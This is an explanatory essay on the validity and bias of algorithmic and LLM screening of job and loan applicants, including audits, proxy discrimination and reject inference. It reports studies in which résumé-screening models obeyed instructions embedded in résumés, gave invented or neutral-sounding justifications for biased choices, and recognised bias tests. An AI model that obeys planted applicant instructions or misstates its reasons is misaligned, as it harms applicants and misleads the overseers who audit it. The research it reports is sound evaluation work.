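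Many employers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read résumés. It is hard to check whether the models choose the right people, because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing applicants. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. They then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

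When the two résumés differed by a single qualification, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the stronger one in 87% of pairs written by one language model and 93% of those written by another. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% and 50%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 76% and 88%. The median model failed to choose in 93% of its errors and picked the weaker candidate in the other 7%, although the smallest Llama model picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Failing to choose does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but many real systems have to rank everyone.

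The researchers also paired equally qualified résumés that differed only in wording and in signals of race and gender, much as name-based audits do. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models picked one résumé in more than 10% of pairs. Some justified the choice with a difference that didn't exist, such as better formatting.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may well score higher. But the test was easier than real screening. When the researchers used real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The test also assumes that the job description correctly determines which candidate is better. A model could get every pair right and still choose poor employees if the description listed the wrong requirements.

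Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method in *Can AI Judge You?* to test whether such systems are ready for use. They created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked four newer models to assess them in six ways, including a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100 and a comparison of two candidates. The results depended heavily on the form of the question. In comparisons, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time.

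Scores out of 100 tracked qualifications best, while yes-or-no decisions could hide large differences. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model always shortlisted all three versions. Scores were also not comparable between models, because the cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that changed models but kept its old cutoff could therefore shortlist different people.

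A second set of tests measured how often models followed instructions they should have ignored. Without safeguards, the models followed about 96% of the instructions embedded in résumés and about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override the hiring rules. When the system clearly separated résumé text from instructions and specified who could make exceptions, the figures fell to under 6% and 1%. Adding an instruction to a résumé does not make an applicant better qualified, so following it is a failure of validity. Roy and colleagues found that safeguards could largely prevent such failures, although their effectiveness varied between models.

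Applicants also use language models to write their applications, and some models help more than others. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Each candidate had eleven letters, so the researchers could keep the candidate the same and change only the model that wrote the letter.

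The scores were highly reliable. When a model scored the same application four times, its scores typically varied by half a point or less, and the nine models ranked the candidates similarly. But they also tended to give higher scores to letters from the same models. When they were given only the letter, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above average and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.53 points below. Most of the difference came from measurable features of style, above all how closely the letter resembled the job advertisement. Some models also scored their own letters higher.

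With the CV included, the advantage of the best writers shrank to about 0.12 points, which could still change who made a shortlist. For each job, Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 candidates with the best CVs letters by Llama 3.1 8B and the 25 weaker candidates letters by DeepSeek V3.2. This pairing, the worst they found, pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. About two more would have dropped out even if everyone had used the same writer, because the scores vary somewhat and the two groups overlap.

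The effect is modest but systematic. The worst case is unlikely, since an employer's strongest applicants won't all use the same weak model. The two lowest-ranked models were small ones that run free on an applicant's own computer, so the people most likely to lose out are those who can't pay for a better one. Employers could not detect this by rerunning their screening tool or comparing it with a competitor's, because the tools agree. The study's measure of a strong candidate is a model's score of the CV, and no one has checked that score against how such people perform at work.

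### Whether to predict at all

Better labels and more careful testing would fix many of these problems, but Wang and colleagues argue that they would not be enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including Upstart's lending model and HireVue's hiring assessments. They raise seven objections, including mismatched labels, and find at least partial evidence for all seven in each of the eight.

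One of the seven is that nobody can predict individual lives very accurately. An institution that rejects someone because of a forecast needs the forecast to be accurate. But much of what determines the outcome is missing from any application, and some of it hasn't happened yet. A borrower may default because of a divorce two years after taking out the loan, and collecting more data about applicants won't reveal that in advance.

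Their main evidence is from criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had access to 137 features, but a simple two-feature formula and people with little or no expertise in criminal justice were nearly as accurate. This suggests that extra complexity adds little, though the tool, the formula and the people may all lack the same useful information. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed far worse in hospitals than its developer had claimed. That is a good reason to distrust developers' figures, but it isn't evidence about the limits of predicting social events, because sepsis is a medical one.

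Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a lender charges a higher rate to borrowers its model classifies as risky, the higher payments make default more likely. The model might correctly predict who will default at that rate, even though some of those borrowers would have repaid at a lower one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before using them. In their February 2023 draft, they call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", whereas their main argument in the version published in 2024 is that it fails "on its own terms". They would require less justification from private firms when people have alternatives, as job seekers do if employers use different criteria.

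Wang and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's hiring models. A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome it predicts above a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Consider again the employer that can interview only 30 of its 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are suitable. If it chose at random, it would interview about three suitable people. Using a model with an AUC of 0.7 would raise that to about ten, assuming the scores of suitable and unsuitable applicants follow bell curves of equal width. The other 20 interviews would go to unsuitable people, and about 90 suitable applicants would miss out.

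Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, usually a person's judgment. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is often noisy, expensive and biased. Roy and colleagues cite 2018 research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that when hiring managers made exceptions to a job test's recommendations, employees tended to leave sooner. This suggests that the managers often knew less than they thought, although length of stay is only part of what most employers want.

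Obermeyer and colleagues' study allows a more detailed comparison, because doctors helped decide who entered the program. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, and 19.2% of these patients were Black. Enrolling the same number of patients at random within each band of the algorithm's scores would have made the figures 3.4% and 18.3%. Enrolling those with the highest predicted number of conditions would have raised them to 7.6% and 29.2%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the algorithm's error, and a model trained to predict chronic conditions would have corrected far more. The simulation is somewhat unfair to the doctors because it leaves out eligibility rules and other practical reasons for not enrolling someone.

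This kind of evidence supports structured selection more than it supports machine learning. Wang and colleagues note that, for a range of tasks, a well-designed formula worked out by hand is about as accurate as a learned model. A rejected applicant can also check and dispute the formula more easily.

They also suggest partial lotteries, which select at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the example above, about 55 of the 300 highest-scoring applicants are suitable. With a strict ranking, the employer interviews ten of them and the other 45 have no chance. With a lottery among the 300, the employer would interview only five or six suitable people, but all 55 would have a one-in-ten chance.

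## Training data that record past discrimination

A model that learns from recruiters' past decisions also learns any prejudice in them, even though nobody programs it to. Suresh and Guttag call the general problem historical bias, where a model learns from the world as it is or was and produces results people don't want. This can happen even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled.

One example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. Search results with 5% women would match the facts but also reinforce a stereotype, so better data could not have settled what the results should look like. Google changed its results to show more women.

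### Why deleting sex from the data isn't enough

Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for a job. Recruiters hire 50 of the men and 30 of the women. If "positive" means "qualified", the rejections are 50 false negatives among the men and 70 among the women. Twenty of the women list a women's chess club on their résumés, and the recruiters hire six of these women.

| | Applicants | Hired | Hire rate |
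|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Women with the club | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Women without the club | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Everyone without the club | 180 | 74 | 41% |

The recruiters hired 30% of women whether or not they listed the club, so the club did not affect their decisions. The employer then deletes sex from the records and trains a model on the remaining data. The model can only compare the 20 applicants who list the club with the 180 who don't, and it finds hire rates of 30% and 41%. It therefore scores club members 11 points lower, with club membership acting as a proxy for sex.

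If the employer had left sex in the data, the model would have assigned the whole penalty to sex and none to the club. Deleting sex helped most of the women, because the remaining data don't distinguish the other 80 from men. Women score 38.9% on average and men 41.1%, a gap of 2.2 points instead of 20. However, real résumés contain many more clues, such as colleges, sports and turns of phrase, and the gap widens again as they add up. The next table assumes that each clue appears only on women's résumés and that the recruiters ignored all of them.

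| Share of women with at least one clue | Women's average score | Men's average score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.9% | 41.1% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 35.7% | 44.3% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 31.8% | 48.2% | 16.4 |
| 100% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 |

Even the smallest of these gaps can matter when the employer uses a threshold. If the club is the only clue and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it interviews all 180 applicants without the club and none of the 20 with it, although the prejudiced recruiters hired six of those 20.

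Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose training the model with the protected attribute included, then giving everyone the average value of that attribute when making predictions. In the example, the model learns that men have a 50% chance, women have a 30% chance, and club membership makes no difference. It then treats every applicant as half man and half woman and gives them all 40%. This removes the proxy effect and loses less accuracy than excluding every suspected proxy. But the employer has to record applicants' sex, and the method doesn't correct for prejudice against the club itself. If the recruiters had hired only two of the 20 club members, the model would still penalize membership.

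Language models can find such clues in ordinary prose. For *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés with no names, differing only in a passage about activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that language models had written. After anonymization and gender-neutral rewording, a few word choices still revealed gender, though ethnicity was much harder to infer.

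A model that can infer someone's background won't necessarily score them differently because of it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The test was not very sensitive, because most of the models shortlisted every candidate.

### Amazon's recruiting tool and St George's

The best-known example of historical bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the Reuters story usually cited for it, relied on five anonymous sources. They said a team in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 the company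 had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure the models would not learn to use others. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. There is no public evidence that any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

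Later accounts often add a cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that Amazon trained the tool on "ten years of its own hiring" and that the tool learned which words predicted rejection. This is a plausible inference, but Dastin reported only that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, and did not say what the label was.

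The label determines whose prejudice, if anyone's, the tool learned. If Amazon's recruiters had hired men and women at the same rate, a model trained on their decisions would probably not have learned to mark down the word "women's". A model that rewarded résumés for resembling earlier ones would still have marked it down, because few earlier résumés contained the word. In that case the bias would have come from who had applied, and more résumés from women might have fixed it.

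A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote software to choose which applicants to interview, and adjusted it until its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. From 1982 the school used it for all initial selections. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports the Commission for Racial Equality's findings after two lecturers complained. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave lower scores to women and to applicants from ethnic minorities, and may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988).

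As the editorial points out, the program reproduced the panel's bias and introduced none of its own. The school had hoped that the program would make selection more consistent, and it probably did, because it applied the same prejudice to every applicant. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report it.

St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing who applied, so the commission recommended that the application form include a question about race. Pope and Sydnor's method also requires data on race.

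### How often employers discriminate

Researchers usually test for this kind of prejudice with a paired audit, in which they submit the same application twice with one detail changed, such as the name. They audited human employers this way long before they audited software.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest such experiment in the United States. Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names. A White name raised the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

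Earlier American experiments mostly found larger proportional gaps, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less. The racial gap also varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because companies that favored men were offset by others that favored women.

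### Language models as recruiters

Amazon trained its models on résumés it had received. A large language model learns from a vast collection of text, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and avoid prejudiced answers. An employer that uses such a model to screen applicants inherits any prejudice in that text, which the employer had no part in choosing. It also inherits the developer's corrections, which may do too little or too much.

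Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the employer experiment on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of applicants, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and say yes or no to a phone screening for every applicant.

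The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, and four showed no clear gap. For two of the nine, the gap was so small that it might be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The table shows seven of the 14 models. A plus sign means an advantage for White names or for men.

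| Model | Released | Racial gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

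Gao and colleagues put the gap among human employers at 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's was larger. Kline and colleagues report a human gap of 2.1 points as their main result, which is almost equal to the model's. But GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, while employers contacted only 24%. With a gap of two points, the model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so its rejections were about a quarter more common for Black names.

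Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurred because developers' further training overcorrected at first and later became more neutral. The OpenAI models fit this account, but GLM-5.1 does not, because it was the newest model in the study and had the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. The claim about older models rests only on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers did not test the effect of the training.

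Newer models may show a smaller gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Black applicants received higher ratings by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias.

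Results can also change when the test becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in a simple test when they instructed the models not to discriminate. When they kept those instructions but added details such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help detect the bias, because it contained neutral-sounding justifications for the biased decisions.

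In another of their tests, the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The researchers compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, and again found bias. To remove it, they changed the numbers a model uses internally to represent a text. They averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people, treated the difference between the two averages as a "race direction", and moved every résumé to the midpoint along it. This usually cut the gaps to under one point. Like Pope and Sydnor's method, it gives everyone the same value for race. An employer can't do this with a rented commercial model because it has no access to the model's internals.

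A model can also favor different groups in different tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for the men, although the same model advanced women more often in Gao and colleagues' study.

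Part of this salary gap came from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive", while the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording and retested four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Where the researchers could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

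### Language models as mortgage underwriters

The mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction from most of the recent hiring results. They took real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they made a second version with the same income, loan and debts, but set in a mostly White neighborhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. This gave 8,373 pairs across five states.

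Three of the four models denied applications significantly more often when the same application had a minority neighborhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, 20.6 percentage points more than when the same applications had a White neighborhood. Mistral-7B's decisions hardly changed with the neighborhood.

The models' reasons for denial also changed with the neighborhood, even for Mistral-7B, which denied 20.9% of each version in the comparison for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. When Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 8% of the White-neighborhood versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", and American rules require lenders to state specific reasons. Llama-3.1-8B cited the collateral more often in minority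 neighborhoods, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both versions.

These models do not seem to have copied lenders' habits closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis showing that real lenders give collateral as a reason for denial less often for applicants of color than for comparable White applicants. However, lenders also give "other" as a reason more often for applicants of color.

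The researchers then tried three instructions to counter bias: make fair decisions that comply with the law, ignore the neighborhood, and act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's denial rate was for the minority-neighborhood version, averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
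|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

None of the instructions helped every model, and telling a model to act as an examiner widened the gap in three of the four. Asking the models to be fair also made their reasons vaguer. Without instructions, they gave "other" as the reason significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. When asked to be fair, they did so in 35. The instructions may have had less effect because they were in a format that the models had not been trained on.

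The study provides limited evidence about actual lending. All four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and lenders would more likely use larger ones. A real lender had denied all the original applications, so the study provides no evidence about strong applicants, among whom the gaps might be smaller. The prompt listed the neighborhood's minority share as a percentage alongside income and debt but left out credit scores and savings. With so little other information, the models may have given the neighborhood more weight than they would in a full application.

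As in hiring, the direction of the bias can depend on what the model is asked. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, described applicants as Black or White and varied their credit scores. At low scores, the same version of Mistral-7B suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants but was more confident about approving them. Someone auditing only approvals would have concluded that the model favored Black applicants.

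### Why the hiring and mortgage results differ

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. As a recruiter it favored Black names by 3 points, and as an underwriter it denied applications from minority neighborhoods 12 points more often. Both results can be right because one study varied names and the other varied the neighborhood's minority share. A name hints at one person's race, which developers have probably trained models to handle cautiously. Minority share is a statistic about a place, and a model may treat it as information about risk, especially when it appears among the financial details.

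The tasks and applicants also differed. Gao and colleagues invented applicants with ordinary work histories for entry-level jobs, while Agarwal and colleagues used people whom lenders had turned down. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the sign. Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test used names and found no clear gap, which suggests that the type of clue matters, but their models were also newer and mostly much larger. A better test would give the same mortgage applications to the same models, once with only a name and once with only a neighborhood.

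### What paired audits can miss

In a paired audit, a consistent gap is good evidence that the changed detail affected the decision. Finding no gap is weaker evidence of fairness. It is harder to tell whether a gap between real groups of applicants shows an error, because their qualifications may differ.

The model trained on the chess-club data has no access to names or sex, so an auditor who changed "Emily" to "Ryan" would get the same score every time and find no bias, even though the model would mark down every woman who listed the club. To find the penalty, the auditor would have to think of changing the club. Most of the language-model audits described here also vary only race and gender, so they would miss a bias against older applicants, even if many models shared it.

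Language models can also detect that they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. Without prompting, the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four applicants equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties may mean only that the applications were otherwise identical. To get any information from rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison by placing it among applications of varying quality.

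When Chen and Xiao made models choose between résumés without allowing ties, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and minority versions appeared to be selected only 39% as often as Anglo ones. The difference disappeared when they allowed ties. Position also mattered in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, where being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

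A deployed system adds its own instructions, thresholds and human reviewers to the model, and any of these can change the outcome. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model make the decision, and describe their experiment as a worst case. Audits of a model's yes-or-no answers may also miss changes in rank. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using 100 invented candidates. Scores and shortlists stayed within their limits for every group, but measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of the ranking's quality each gave borderline results. One of these came from the neutral version of the résumés, so it can't be a sign of bias.

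Kline and colleagues sent applications to real employers, which tests the whole hiring process up to the employer's first contact with the applicant. The racial gaps they found varied little with the company that supplied an employer's hiring website, which suggests that screening software was not the main cause. Their fieldwork ended before employers had access to today's language models. Repeating the experiment could show whether the gaps have changed, but not whether a person or a program rejected an applicant.

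## Missing and noisy data about borrowers

A lender's records can lead a model to make wrong predictions even if nobody who made the records was prejudiced. The records contain no repayment outcomes for people the lender refused, and they contain much more information about some borrowers than others.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them. Its training data therefore have labels only for applicants it accepted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. But the lender uses the resulting model on everyone who applies, including the kinds of people it used to reject. Some applicants also turn down loans, probably partly for private reasons that the application doesn't record (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*).

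How much this matters depends on why the labels are missing. Let X be an applicant's recorded features, let y be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if they would repay, and let a be 1 if the lender accepts them and 0 if it doesn't. The labels are "missing at random" if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

In words, among applicants with the same recorded features, those who would repay are no more likely to be accepted than those who would default. This is true of a lender that applies a fixed formula to the recorded features and nothing else. The labels are "missing not at random" if

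P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X)

This happens when the decision depends on something related to repayment that isn't among the model's inputs. In an example from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), staff reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (an English court order to pay a debt), which the model doesn't use.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records. A loan officer phones them all and refuses the 400 who can't explain how they would repay. Of the 600 who get loans, 30 (5%) default. Of the 400 refused, 80 (20%) would have defaulted. The true default rate for people with this record is 11%, but a model trained on the accepted loans will predict 5%. If the lender then replaces the phone calls with the model and approves all 1,000, it will have 110 defaults instead of the 50 it expected. If the lender had chosen the 600 at random,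 about 66 of them would have defaulted and the model would have learned the right rate.

Labels that are missing at random can also cause problems. If a lender's formula refuses everyone with an income below $30,000, the lender has no outcomes for them, so a model can only extrapolate from borrowers who earn more.

### How little the accepted loans reveal

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyzes the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer loans. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 4.2%. These figures don't show what the default rate would have been if the bank had accepted everyone.

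The bank rejected 5,780 applicants. If all of them would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 169 ÷ 9,780, or 1.7%. If all of them would have defaulted, it would be (169 + 5,780) ÷ 9,780, or 60.8%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment data alone can't rule out any figure in between. Ten times as many applications in the same proportions would give the same range.

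The bank can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people it rejected. For example, if it assumes that they would have defaulted one to five times as often as accepted applicants, the range becomes 4.2% to 14.2%.

A common approach gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. This works poorly here because the bank accepted 63.4% of applicants who were already customers but only 6.5% of new ones. About 250 borrowers therefore have to represent all 3,872 new customers who applied. Under Bücker's weights, one borrower counts as 307 people, and the 4,000 loans are about as informative as 342 equally weighted ones.

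The choice of assumption can also change who gets credit. Rambachan and colleagues used personal loan applications to a large Australian bank to build several risk scores, each with a different assumption about how much hidden factors had influenced past approvals. The scores differed considerably in which applicants they rated as low risk. In an analysis that ignored hidden factors, an existing score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Hidden factors might account for that difference, so the researchers calculated how strong those factors would have to be for it to vanish. People who know the bank can then judge whether hidden factors that strong are plausible.

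### Reject inference and a test with random approvals

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters. Another scores them with a model trained on accepted applicants and labels those above a certain risk as defaulters. A third, called parceling, groups them by score and assumes that each group would have defaulted at a higher rate than accepted applicants with similar scores. If 5% of accepted applicants in a group defaulted, the lender might use its own judgment to assume a rate of 8% for the rejected ones.

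*Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract on credit scoring, reports that some specialists argue any benefit from reject inference methods is pure chance, while others argue that the methods bring moderate improvements. The dispute has been hard to settle because most studies tested the methods on accepted applicants, although the methods are meant to account for rejected ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues first showed how misleading it can be to test a lending model only on previously accepted applicants. They simulated a lender that repeatedly accepted the applicants its model rated safest, observed whether they repaid, and retrained the model. The bad rate, the share of defaulters among the applicants the model would accept, was 1.4% when measured on previously accepted applicants but about 21% on a representative sample of all applicants.

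The first figure is so low because earlier versions of the model had already removed most of the defaulters from the test data. The full pool of applicants also includes risky people unlike anyone in the training data, and the model rates some of them as safe.

For a test on real loans, they used data from Monedo, an online lender where several of them had worked. The data cover 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, with 2,409 features for each. Monedo had approved 1,967 of these at random, including applications it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

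With these loans, the researchers could compare methods of reject inference on the people a lender has to judge. Their own method first sets aside the rejected applicants who are least like accepted ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable. It also sets aside those who are most like accepted applicants, because they add little information. A simple model then scores the remaining applicants and labels only those with very high or very low scores. The method adds more predicted defaulters than predicted repayers to the training data. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

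The table shows AUC and the average bad rate if the lender accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. AUC here measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by a score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
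| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few (the new method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant as a defaulter did far more harm than ignoring the missing data. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that between 16% and 27% of those it rejected would have repaid. The established methods made almost no difference, while the new one gave a modest improvement by leaving most rejected applicants out. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, are similarly cautious and label the rejected applicants closest to known cases.

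Correcting the evaluation helped much more. Kozodoi and colleagues gave each rejected applicant a probability of default based on an earlier score. They then drew random outcomes from those probabilities many times and averaged the model's results over accepted and rejected applicants together. When they ignored rejected applicants, their estimates of a model's AUC were typically off by 0.123. The correction reduced this error to 0.011.

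Lenders use such estimates to decide how many applicants to accept, so a lender that underestimates its defaults will lend too much. In a simulation where loans averaged $375 and each default lost half the money, better training added $2.97 of profit per loan and better evaluation added $29.27. The loan sizes and interest rates came from American statistics, so these figures are not Monedo's actual profits.

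Monedo fully automated its approvals, so its missing labels are closer to missing at random than those of a bank whose staff often overrule the score. In the simulations, the corrected evaluation became less accurate as overrides increased, but it remained much better than an evaluation based only on accepted loans.

### What random approval would cost

Any lender can run the same kind of test. Suppose the German bank had approved 500 of its 5,780 rejected applicants at random and 100 of them had defaulted. The default rate among rejected applicants would then be about 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. The rate for all 9,780 applicants would be between about 11.5% and 15.6%, instead of between 1.7% and 60.8%.

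If the bank earned $500 on each repaid loan and lost $5,000 on each default, it would lose $300,000 on the 500 loans. The loans could also harm the 100 people who defaulted. The bank could reduce both its loss and the harm by making the loans small, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

A lender might instead find out how some rejected applicants repaid other lenders. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a method for choosing which missing outcomes to recover when estimating a model's largest errors. It favors cases where the outcome is uncertain, would greatly change the size of the error, and is cheap to obtain. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes with this method typically removed 61% of the uncertainty they caused, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%. However, the best cases to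 recover depend on the model being tested, whereas a random sample can also be used to test any later model.

### Whether the data can identify the correction

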